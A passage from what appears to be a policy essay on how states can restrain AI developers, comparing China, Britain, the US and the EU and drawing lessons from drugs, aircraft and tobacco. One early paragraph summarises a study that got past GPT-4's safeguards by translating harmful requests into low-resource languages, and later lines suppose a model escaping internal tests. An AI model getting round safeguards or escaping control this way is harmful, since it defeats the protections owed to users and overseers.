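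Medicines regulators have an established way to borrow expertise, called regulatory reliance, in which one country's regulator uses another's assessment in place of its own. In 2021 guidance, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised the borrowing regulator to give the assessment significant weight but remain responsible for the decision. The WHO also runs a scheme in which it evaluates a medicine and, if the manufacturer agrees, shares its full confidential report with national regulators. The regulators check that the company is selling them the same product the WHO evaluated, consider local conditions, and aim to decide within 90 days.

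AI regulators would struggle with each step. An AI model changes far more often than a tablet, so the company would have to certify which version it is selling. Full reports are also scarce, because neither the British nor the American testing body publishes everything it finds.

Local conditions also matter, especially language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-4 for 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. That model is long out of date, and developers have since worked on the problem. But a Zulu-speaking patient still can't learn much from a British test in English about how an assistant will answer her, and South Africa could check its answers in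 Zulu more easily than Britain could.

A country that relies on another country's safety tests also inherits their mistakes. Indonesia had accepted the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which rested on mistaken assumptions. But it grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did. Indonesia didn't need the capacity to certify the aircraft, which it lacked, to act on two crashes within five months. A country that relies on foreign AI tests should likewise keep the power to stop a product when local evidence shows that it is harmful.

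A government could suspend a feature whenever any of three trusted foreign bodies publishes evidence of a serious fault, until the developer shows that the fault is fixed. A single official could administer this simple rule. It should require published evidence because foreign governments can issue orders for reasons unrelated to a fault. A country that copied the American order of June 2026 would have cut off its own hospitals for reasons that the US government had not explained.

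### Pooling staff and markets

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing medicines together in 2013 through a scheme called ZaZiBoNa. Other southern African countries joined later. One country's experts write the first report on an application, another's review it, and all of them discuss it before each government makes its own decision. Four countries with three AI testers each could share work in the same way. One country might focus on AI medical assistants and another on AI-generated images of real people.

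Governments that pool their demands can also make their combined market worth keeping for a developer. Suppose a developer would have to spend $20 million to test and adapt its assistant for local languages, and it earns $5 million a year in each of ten countries that share those languages. If one country demands the work, the developer needs four years to recover the cost there and may prefer to leave. If all ten demand it, the developer recovers the cost in under five months. The members have to act together, because a government that quietly accepts the unadapted version removes most of the pressure on the developer.

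The Grok blocks show how far Southeast Asia is from that. Three governments acted within a week, and all three later lifted their blocks, according to ContentAsia, but each settled its terms with X separately. Trajano wants ASEAN, the regional association, to agree on common principles on sexual deepfakes and child protection, and notes that it already has a declaration on the online exploitation of children. A shared list of conditions for restoring access would be a modest next step. With such a list, X could not have satisfied the least demanding government first and then cited that agreement to the others.

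### Outside money for a legal defence

A small country with good rules and honest officials can still be unable to afford to defend those rules against a legal claim. Uruguay required health warnings to cover 80% of cigarette packs and allowed each brand only one variety, so that companies could not suggest that some varieties were milder. In 2010 Philip Morris challenged these rules under an investment treaty between Uruguay and Switzerland. Within months the government was considering weaker rules. It kept the original rules after the foundation of Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, offered to help pay for the defence.

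The arbitrators rejected all of Philip Morris's claims in July 2016, though one of the three would have upheld its objection to the single-variety rule. They ordered the company to pay $7 million of Uruguay's roughly $10 million in costs.

The company was seeking about $22 million. If Uruguay had put its chance of losing at 30%, its expected damages would have been about $6.6 million, less than the cost of its own lawyers. Legal fees, which a government must pay before it knows whether it will recover any of them, can then be a stronger reason to give in than the risk of damages. In 2015 Bloomberg's foundation and the Gates Foundation set up a $4 million fund to help other countries facing such claims.

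An AI fund of this kind would have to be careful about its donors, because much of the private money for AI safety comes from people with close ties to the developers, and a donor might pay to defend rules that burden a rival. Independent trustees could choose the cases. In Nigeria's settlement, Meta agreed to pay the data protection commission's lawyers directly, which is an arrangement to avoid. Where the law allows it, local groups can also sue on the public's behalf, as the Katiba Institute did in Kenya.

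### Rules for the businesses that use AI

A government that cannot reach a foreign developer can still regulate the banks, hospitals and employers that use the developer's model. *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, calls countries in this position deployer states, and the few countries where companies build the most advanced models developer states. It argues that deployer states can enforce their rules because their own courts and inspectors can reach the businesses using the models. If many such businesses compete, none is powerful enough to dominate the regulator, and those that obey the rules have a reason to report those that don't. The regulator may also find it easier to recruit, since it is not bidding against a few very rich companies for the same people.

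A central bank could let lenders use AI to refuse loans only if they keep a record of each decision and let the customer appeal to a person. It could also require lenders to have contracts under which the supplier gives notice of changes to the model. If a lender's records are missing, the central bank can restrict that lender's licence without evaluating the model. However, a small lender may have trouble getting such a contract from a large developer, and may have to pay for checks that the developer could have done more cheaply for everyone.

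The argument depends on conditions that weak states often lack. Competitors will report each other only if the regulator responds or the courts decide the case before the company breaking the rules has won the market. In a small country, two software firms may supply nearly all the hospitals, leaving few competitors to report violations. Rules for local businesses would have done nothing about Grok, Worldcoin or Meta, which dealt directly with the public.

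A country that only uses AI may be better able to set conditions if it has several suppliers to choose from, because when one refuses, another may accept. If each supplier independently has a 40% chance of accepting a condition, the chance that at least one accepts is 40% with one supplier, 78% with three, and 92% with five. But suppliers often won't decide independently, since a condition that is too expensive for one developer in a small market is probably too expensive for the others.

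The cases loosely fit the claim that governments can act more easily when other suppliers are available, though an agency must still be willing to act. Indonesians who lost Grok could use ChatGPT or Gemini, and few Kenyans relied on Worldcoin, so those governments risked little by acting. Nigerians would have found WhatsApp much harder to replace, because they would have had to get their relatives and customers to move as well, and the Nigerian cases produced the least change. But Nigeria's competition commission held out against the same threat that preceded the other agency's settlement, and Brazil, where WhatsApp is at least as important, got concessions from Meta by asking for something much narrower.

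Counting brands can also overstate how much choice a country has. Ten local AI medical assistants may all run on the same model and share its faults. Two American developers are both subject to the US government, which held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. A country that wants a real alternative needs a supplier under a different government, or a model with published weights that it can run on computers within its borders.

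Using a model with published weights protects a country from a supplier that threatens to leave, but the country then has to find and repair faults in its own copy, which takes specialists it lacks. Hacker and colleagues suggest that deployer states could influence developers by cooperating in international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. This takes fewer specialists. Several countries could share the cost of sending one engineer to the drafting meetings and follow her advice when they vote.

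## Assessing a government against the same tests

An outsider can judge fairly well whether a government could restrain an AI developer, because laws, budgets, staff numbers and past orders are mostly public. The five tests are whether the government can order a developer to stop deployment, evaluate the AI system, decide against the firm, back the order with serious penalties, and keep it in force.

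### A procedure in four steps

1. Name the conduct to be stopped, including the kind of firm, the product and the place. "Unsafe AI" is too vague. "A foreign developer selling its newest model here before it has repaired a known fault" is specific enough.
2. Apply the five tests to that conduct alone, and write down the law, the office and the staff behind each answer.
3. For each power, look for one past occasion when officials used it, and note what the firm did next.
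4. Ask what the firm would have done without the state.

The answers depend heavily on the conduct in question. Britain's online safety law lets it act against a chatbot that makes sexual images of real people, but Britain has no law written for a model that is unusually good at hacking.

A power should score high if officials have used it successfully, low if they used it and it failed, and "untested" if nobody has used it. In May 2026, American export-control law would have been rated untested, because the statute was broad but nobody had ever used it to take an AI model off sale. The Commerce Department used it to shut down two models a month later.

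For the last step, an assessor can compare release dates across countries and look at rivals the order does not cover. Suppose a developer announces a model for 1 June, then releases it on 1 July in most countries but on 1 October in the country under assessment. The delay there is four months, but one of those months applied everywhere, so the state probably caused no more than three. The figure could be lower if the developer needed the time to translate its product, or higher if this government's objections also caused the delay elsewhere.

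Two people should score a government separately and then compare their scores. The coders in Birhane and colleagues' study of capture often disagreed about individual news articles, and judging a whole government is no easier.

### What the state capacity index counts

An assessor might hope to look up a score instead of doing this work. Political scientists often use the one from *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021), which combines 21 indicators for up to 163 countries a year. The indicators, such as tax revenue, police numbers and the frequency of censuses, cover a state's ability to raise revenue, to keep order and defend its territory, and to administer policy.

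The method treats capacity as something nobody can observe directly but which affects every indicator:

indicator = constant + weight × capacity + error

Hanson and Sigman estimate the weights and each country's capacity together by computer, and indicators that track capacity closely have more influence than erratic ones. They also tried estimating two or three separate kinds of capacity, but only the version with a single kind consistently produced stable estimates. They conclude that the different kinds support one another. For example, a state needs administrators to collect the taxes that pay their salaries.

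That is a reasonable way to compare states across half a century, but it measures little that is relevant to AI. A government that hired thousands of police officers and held more frequent censuses would probably score higher without gaining anyone who can test a model. The data also stop in 2015, and the copy on QoG's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index* page has no later years.

Hanson and Sigman leave out independence on purpose. They exclude what Mann called despotic power to separate what a state can do from how its politics work. They would probably object to the four-step procedure for a similar reason. Researchers who judge capacity by results in one policy area may mistake a government that chose not to act for one that could not. Broadstreet's *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* likewise notes that states do not always use all the capacity they have.

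The objection is sound for a study of capacity alone. Predicting whether a government will restrain a developer also requires knowing whether it is willing to. Scoring the tests separately distinguishes capacity from willingness.

### What the readiness index counts

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) compile the Government AI Readiness Index for the consultancy Oxford Insights. It ranks 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped under six headings: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Its central question is "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?"

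Most of this concerns using AI and helping it spread. The United States ranks first, with the world's highest scores for AI infrastructure and for development and diffusion. A large AI industry therefore raises a country's score, but it also makes the government more dependent on AI companies for investment and jobs, so a rising score in those two categories could mean that restraint is becoming harder.

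Policy capacity, governance and resilience are closer to regulation. Simple averages of the published scores show how much the choice of headings matters.

| Country | Official rank | Average of all six scores | Average of policy capacity, governance and resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 87.7 | 84.4 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 80.9 | 91.9 |
| China | 8 | 77.2 | 87.0 |

The United States has the highest average across all six headings but the lowest across the three. Even the three-heading average is a poor guide to restraint, since it ranks Britain first although Britain has no law for stopping a frontier model. Britain scores 100 for policy capacity, which covers a government's plans for AI, the resources it commits to them and its international cooperation. Australia, Egypt and Serbia also score 100 for policy capacity.

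The published ranks are also uncertain. Iida and colleagues had to replace a first edition that contained wrong scores, and they think China's rank understates its abilities because outsiders can see so little of what its government does. The OECD separately measures how well prepared governments are to use AI themselves, but it has no 2025 data for the United States, which did not take part.

These indices can still help at the start of an assessment. A country with a very low score for administration will probably struggle to enforce any rule, and one with no AI policy is unlikely to have a testing body.

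### Counting bills in American states

Another shortcut is to count laws. In a study for the Brookings Institution, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 AI bills from all 50 American states. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. The conditions were the age of the population, income per head, poverty, the governor's party and how the state usually votes.

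States that lean Democratic and have young populations tended to introduce many bills, as did high-income states with Democratic governors. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington fit both descriptions. States that lean Republican introduced fewer bills, as did states with older and poorer populations and states with older populations and a Republican governor.

Denford and colleagues infer that some states lack the money and staff to act, while others have them but oppose regulation. The distinction is useful because a grant or a shared testing body could help with a lack of resources but not with opposition. The statistical support is weaker than the neat pattern suggests. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so 50 states provide fewer than two examples of each combination on average.

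More importantly, the study counts the bills legislators introduce. Most bills never pass, and some that do are never enforced. Denford and colleagues place Colorado among the states that introduce many bills on AI governance, but its pioneering discrimination law never took effect. Texas is in the group with few bills protecting individuals, yet its attorney general used an ordinary consumer law to make Pieces Technologies correct its claims to hospitals. A better count would record how many AI rules are in force and how often officials have used them.

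### China: wide reach, sharp swings

To compare governments, an assessor has to ask each one about the same conduct. Suppose a developer is about to release, or has just released, a general-purpose model with a serious fault in its safeguards. Could the government keep the model from the public in its own territory until the developer fixes the fault?

China's government could almost certainly restrain commercial AI deployment. In 2023 it issued interim measures on generative AI. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, describes them as the country's first binding regulation on the subject. Companies whose services to the public could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and in practice officials treat this as approval before launch. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the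 internet regulator, had registered 302 services.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what officials check. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The 31 risks, such as subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, concern the content of answers, so a model could pass every check and still be able to break into a computer network.

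Baidu's experience suggests that the review delays releases. The company presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but admitted only invited users at first. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, 16 days after the measures took effect. Several rivals, including SenseTime and Baichuan, opened their chatbots on the same day, which would be unlikely if each had only been waiting until its product was ready. Baidu may also have needed the time to improve Ernie Bot or find enough computers.

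Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The measures would therefore probably not cover a model that escapes during an internal test.

#### From draft to final text

Officials softened the 2023 measures before issuing them. The April draft let regulators fine violators and permanently end their services. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) reports that the final text dropped both penalties. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators first tell the company to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if it refuses or the breach is serious. The final text also omits the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model that produced forbidden content.

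The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang sees this as industrial policy. In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (2023), Zhang argues that the government is trying to strengthen the industry and that the measures hinder it much less than people assume. Zhang adds in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that such rules give the Chinese public little protection. The registration requirement shows that the rules do restrain companies, but they may do more to protect the government from criticism than users from faulty products.

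#### The campaign against platform companies

The campaign against internet companies from 2020 to 2022 is the best evidence of how severely the Chinese state can punish companies. It began when regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised more than $34 billion. According to ProMarket, which published an extract from Zhang's book *High Wire*, the competition authority fined Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan a combined $3.3 billion in 2021. Alibaba's fine equaled 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, or about 15 days' worth. The ride-hailing company Didi faced a security review two days after listing its shares in New York, and app stores had to remove its app. By March 2022, Chinese technology companies had lost $2 trillion in market value from their peak.

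The pressure then eased. In March 2022 a deputy prime minister promised more predictable rules, and Didi's app returned to app stores in January 2023. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant.

A government can hurt companies without changing what they do. Zhang told Project Syndicate in *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…* that the campaign seemed to have had few if any good results. It failed to bring in new competitors and seemed to strengthen the dominant companies, though one of its stated aims was to weaken their dominance.

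Zhang describes Chinese regulation as cycles of easing and tightening. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interviewer summarises her model as "hierarchy, volatility, and fragility". Power is concentrated at the top, so agencies tend to hold back until the leadership signals a change, then compete to show their zeal. The resulting damage eventually leads the leadership to retreat. In her ProMarket extract, Zhang also reports the harsher view of the China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette that the campaign mainly let officials demonstrate their loyalty before a party congress.

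By Zhang's account, endurance is China's weakest point. She also warns in *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* (University of Cologne) that top officials may recognise the full harm from AI too late to reverse it.

#### The rules on human-like AI

On 15 July 2026 China began enforcing rules on AI services that simulate a person and offer continuing emotional contact, such as virtual partners. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the duties. A company must assess the safety of such a service and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the company has done so before listing the app. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and must remind users who show signs of dependence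 that they are talking to a machine.

As in 2023, the final rules were narrower than the draft. In a law firm's commentary, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, 贾 and 龙 (2026) point out that "emotional interaction", the key term in the December 2025 draft, needed a clearer definition. The final text requires the interaction to be ongoing and excludes customer service, work assistants and education.

Officials can order a company to stop the service, but the fines are small for a large company. The highest fine under the rules themselves is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. Alibaba had sales of roughly $137 billion in the year to March 2025, or about $30,000 every seven seconds.

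Even so, large companies did more than the rules required. On 4 July Alibaba and ByteDance told users they would shut down customisable AI characters on the day the rules took effect, according to Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature in June, and users protested at losing their chat histories, reports The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026). One user told Fortune (2026) that she still missed her AI companion. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* says millions of people had built relationships with these characters.

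Given the timing and the protests, the companies probably would not have dropped these features without the rules, yet the rules allow companions for adults. The companies cited uncertainty about what the rules required, according to Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*. They may have remembered 2021, when regulators punished Alibaba far more severely, or decided that the features earned too little to justify an annual review. Either way, vague rules and a feared regulator restrained more conduct than was required, and adults who used the characters harmlessly lost them.

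### The United Kingdom: good testers without a statute

Britain's AI Security Institute can probably evaluate a frontier model better than any other public body, but nobody in the British government has a clear legal power to stop one from being deployed.

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government chose to leave AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, and published a plan that gave them five principles to apply. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and no such legislation has been passed.

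If the institute found a serious fault before a release, it could tell the developer, warn other agencies and perhaps publish what it found, but the developer would decide what to do. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious harm. The regulations lapse after 30 days, and Parliament can reject them sooner. No government has used this power, and a court might doubt that a fault in a model qualifies as an emergency before it has hurt anyone.

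Other British regulators have used their own powers on AI products. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, issued a preliminary notice that could have led to a ban on My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. The commissioner suspected that Snap, the app's owner, had not properly assessed the risks to children. Snap kept the chatbot running while it produced a better assessment, and the commissioner closed the case in May 2024. The threat probably caused the new assessment, since Snap had launched the product without one that satisfied the regulator. Outsiders know much less about whether the chatbot became safer.

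Ofcom, the online safety regulator that investigated Grok, has less power over companies with no business in Britain. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. Frontier developers would be easier to pressure because they have British offices and customers, but only if they broke an existing law.

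The hardest part of assessing Britain is working out what its testers add. Developers repair many of the faults the institute reports, but they might have found some anyway or heard about them from outside researchers. The institute could help by publishing, after a delay, how many serious faults it reported, how many of those the developer already knew about, and how many the developer repaired before release.

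### Four governments compared

The scores below apply only to the faulty model described above. "Strong" means officials have used the power or skill and it worked. "Untested" means they have it but have not used it in this way.

| Test | China | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it order a stop? | Strong: officials review public services before launch and can suspend them | Weak: no frontier AI law, and other laws cover only some products | Partial: an export-control order worked in June 2026, but no court has ruled on it | Untested: the Commission can request a withdrawal and fine a refusal |
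| Can it judge the system? | Partial: it checks answers on a large scale, but outsiders see little testing for dangerous abilities | Strong: about 100 specialists test leading models, if the developers agree | Partial: a skilled but small centre, whose findings had little effect in June | Partial: a legal right of access, but only 36 people in the unit |
| Can it decide against the firm? | Partial: regulators can defy companies but not the party leadership | Untested: the testers have no decision to make, and their ministry seeks AI investment | Partial: officials overruled Anthropic, reportedly after a rival raised the alarm | Untested: an official admits that the EU may hesitate over American firms |
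| Can it make the order hurt? | Strong: companies withdrew products despite tiny fines | Weak: no penalty for releasing such a model | Strong: Anthropic complied within hours of a threat of criminal charges | Untested: fines of up to 3% of turnover, none so far |
| Can it keep the rule in force? | Partial: control of political content lasts, while pressure on companies comes and goes | Weak: there is no binding rule to keep | Weak: the order lasted 18 days, and no statute replaced it | Partial: duties for general-purpose models began on time, but others slipped by over a year |

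Some of these scores are debatable. The American order may have ended after 18 days because Anthropic had repaired the fault, which would be a success. It still scores low because a company releasing a similar model next month would not know whether the government would act again.

China has the best scores, but that does not make its system a model for others. The five tests measure only whether a government can restrain a company, not whether it does so fairly or for good reasons. The powers behind China's scores also let officials remove political criticism, and companies have little chance of challenging an order in court.

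The scores depend on the conduct being assessed. Britain's score for ordering a stop rises from weak to strong, or nearly strong, if the conduct is a chatbot making sexual images of real people. Every government in the table scores badly if a model breaks out of a developer's internal tests, because none has published a rule that clearly lets officials intervene before the escape.

### Lessons from older technologies

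| Case | What governments did | Which test mattered most | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs: thalidomide, United States, 1960–62 | The FDA kept the drug off the market | Ordering a stop: the law allowed delay while questions were open | A medicine treats a few illnesses, while a model has thousands of uses |
| Aircraft: the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Regulators grounded it after two crashes | Judging the system: the FAA had delegated most of the work and missed a key change | Airlines cannot copy an aircraft or hide one |
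| Nuclear power: United States, 1974–75 | Congress separated regulation from promotion | Deciding against the firm: the old agency had to do both | A reactor takes years to build and stays where it is |
| Ozone: the Montreal Protocol, from 1987 | Governments eliminated about 99% of the listed gases | Keeping the rule in force: trade limits and payments brought every country in | Scientists can measure the gases in the open air |
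| Tobacco: Uruguay, 2010–16 | The government kept its warning and branding rules | Keeping the rule in force: outside money paid for the legal defence | Cigarettes change little, so an old rule still fits |

In these cases, governments refused approval, grounded a product, reorganised an agency, limited trade or outlasted a lawsuit, and none of the outcomes depended on the size of a fine.

Five cases cannot show how often any of these methods works, and neither can one government's short record. If companies ignored half of a government's orders, there would be about a 6% chance that they obeyed its first four (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). There would be a 50% chance that any single order was obeyed, as the American order of June 2026 was. A few cases can still show that something is possible or disprove a sweeping claim, such as the claim that states can no longer stop AI companies at all.

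Famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember thalidomide because one official held out and was proved right, and the 737 MAX because hundreds of people died. Suppose governments tried 100 times to restrain a technology and succeeded 30 times. If half of the successes and a tenth of the failures became well known, a reader would hear of 15 successes and seven failures and conclude that governments succeed about two-thirds of the time. The bias can run the other way when disasters attract more attention than quiet successes. Readers hardly ever hear of attempts that politicians abandoned before drafting a law.

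A researcher can reduce this bias by choosing the cases before knowing how they ended. She could follow every product that one regulator investigated in a given year, or every AI company that received a formal request from the European Commission. This would mean reading many files, but it would show roughly how often firms change their conduct.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

A general-purpose model has so many uses that a good test result covers little of what people will do with it. Testing 20 uses in 10 languages takes 200 separate tests, and users will soon find uses beyond those 20. A drug regulator faces a milder version of this problem when doctors prescribe a medicine for an illness that the company never studied.

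When products are replaced quickly, each month of review takes up more of their time on the market. A new medicine may sell for 12 years before cheaper copies appear, so a ten-month review takes up about 7% of that time. If an AI developer replaces its model after six months, a one-month review takes up about 17%. Boeing spent more than five years developing the 737 MAX, which gave regulators time to ask questions, though they asked too few. An AI regulator has to prepare its tests before it knows exactly what the next model can do.

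Some differences favour the government. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it worldwide in an afternoon, whereas a drug company has to recall tablets from pharmacies and patients' homes. The developer can also record every request, which would let investigators see how people misused the product.

The closest precedent for restricting a model after its weights are published is probably the control of encryption software. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. The federal government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. By then a publisher had printed the program's code as a book, which people abroad could scan to get a working copy. The government gave up most of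 the controls in 2000.

Unlike PGP, which ran on an ordinary home computer, the largest open models need equipment that few people own. Many users therefore rent computers from cloud companies, which a government can still regulate. Fewer will need to rent as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.
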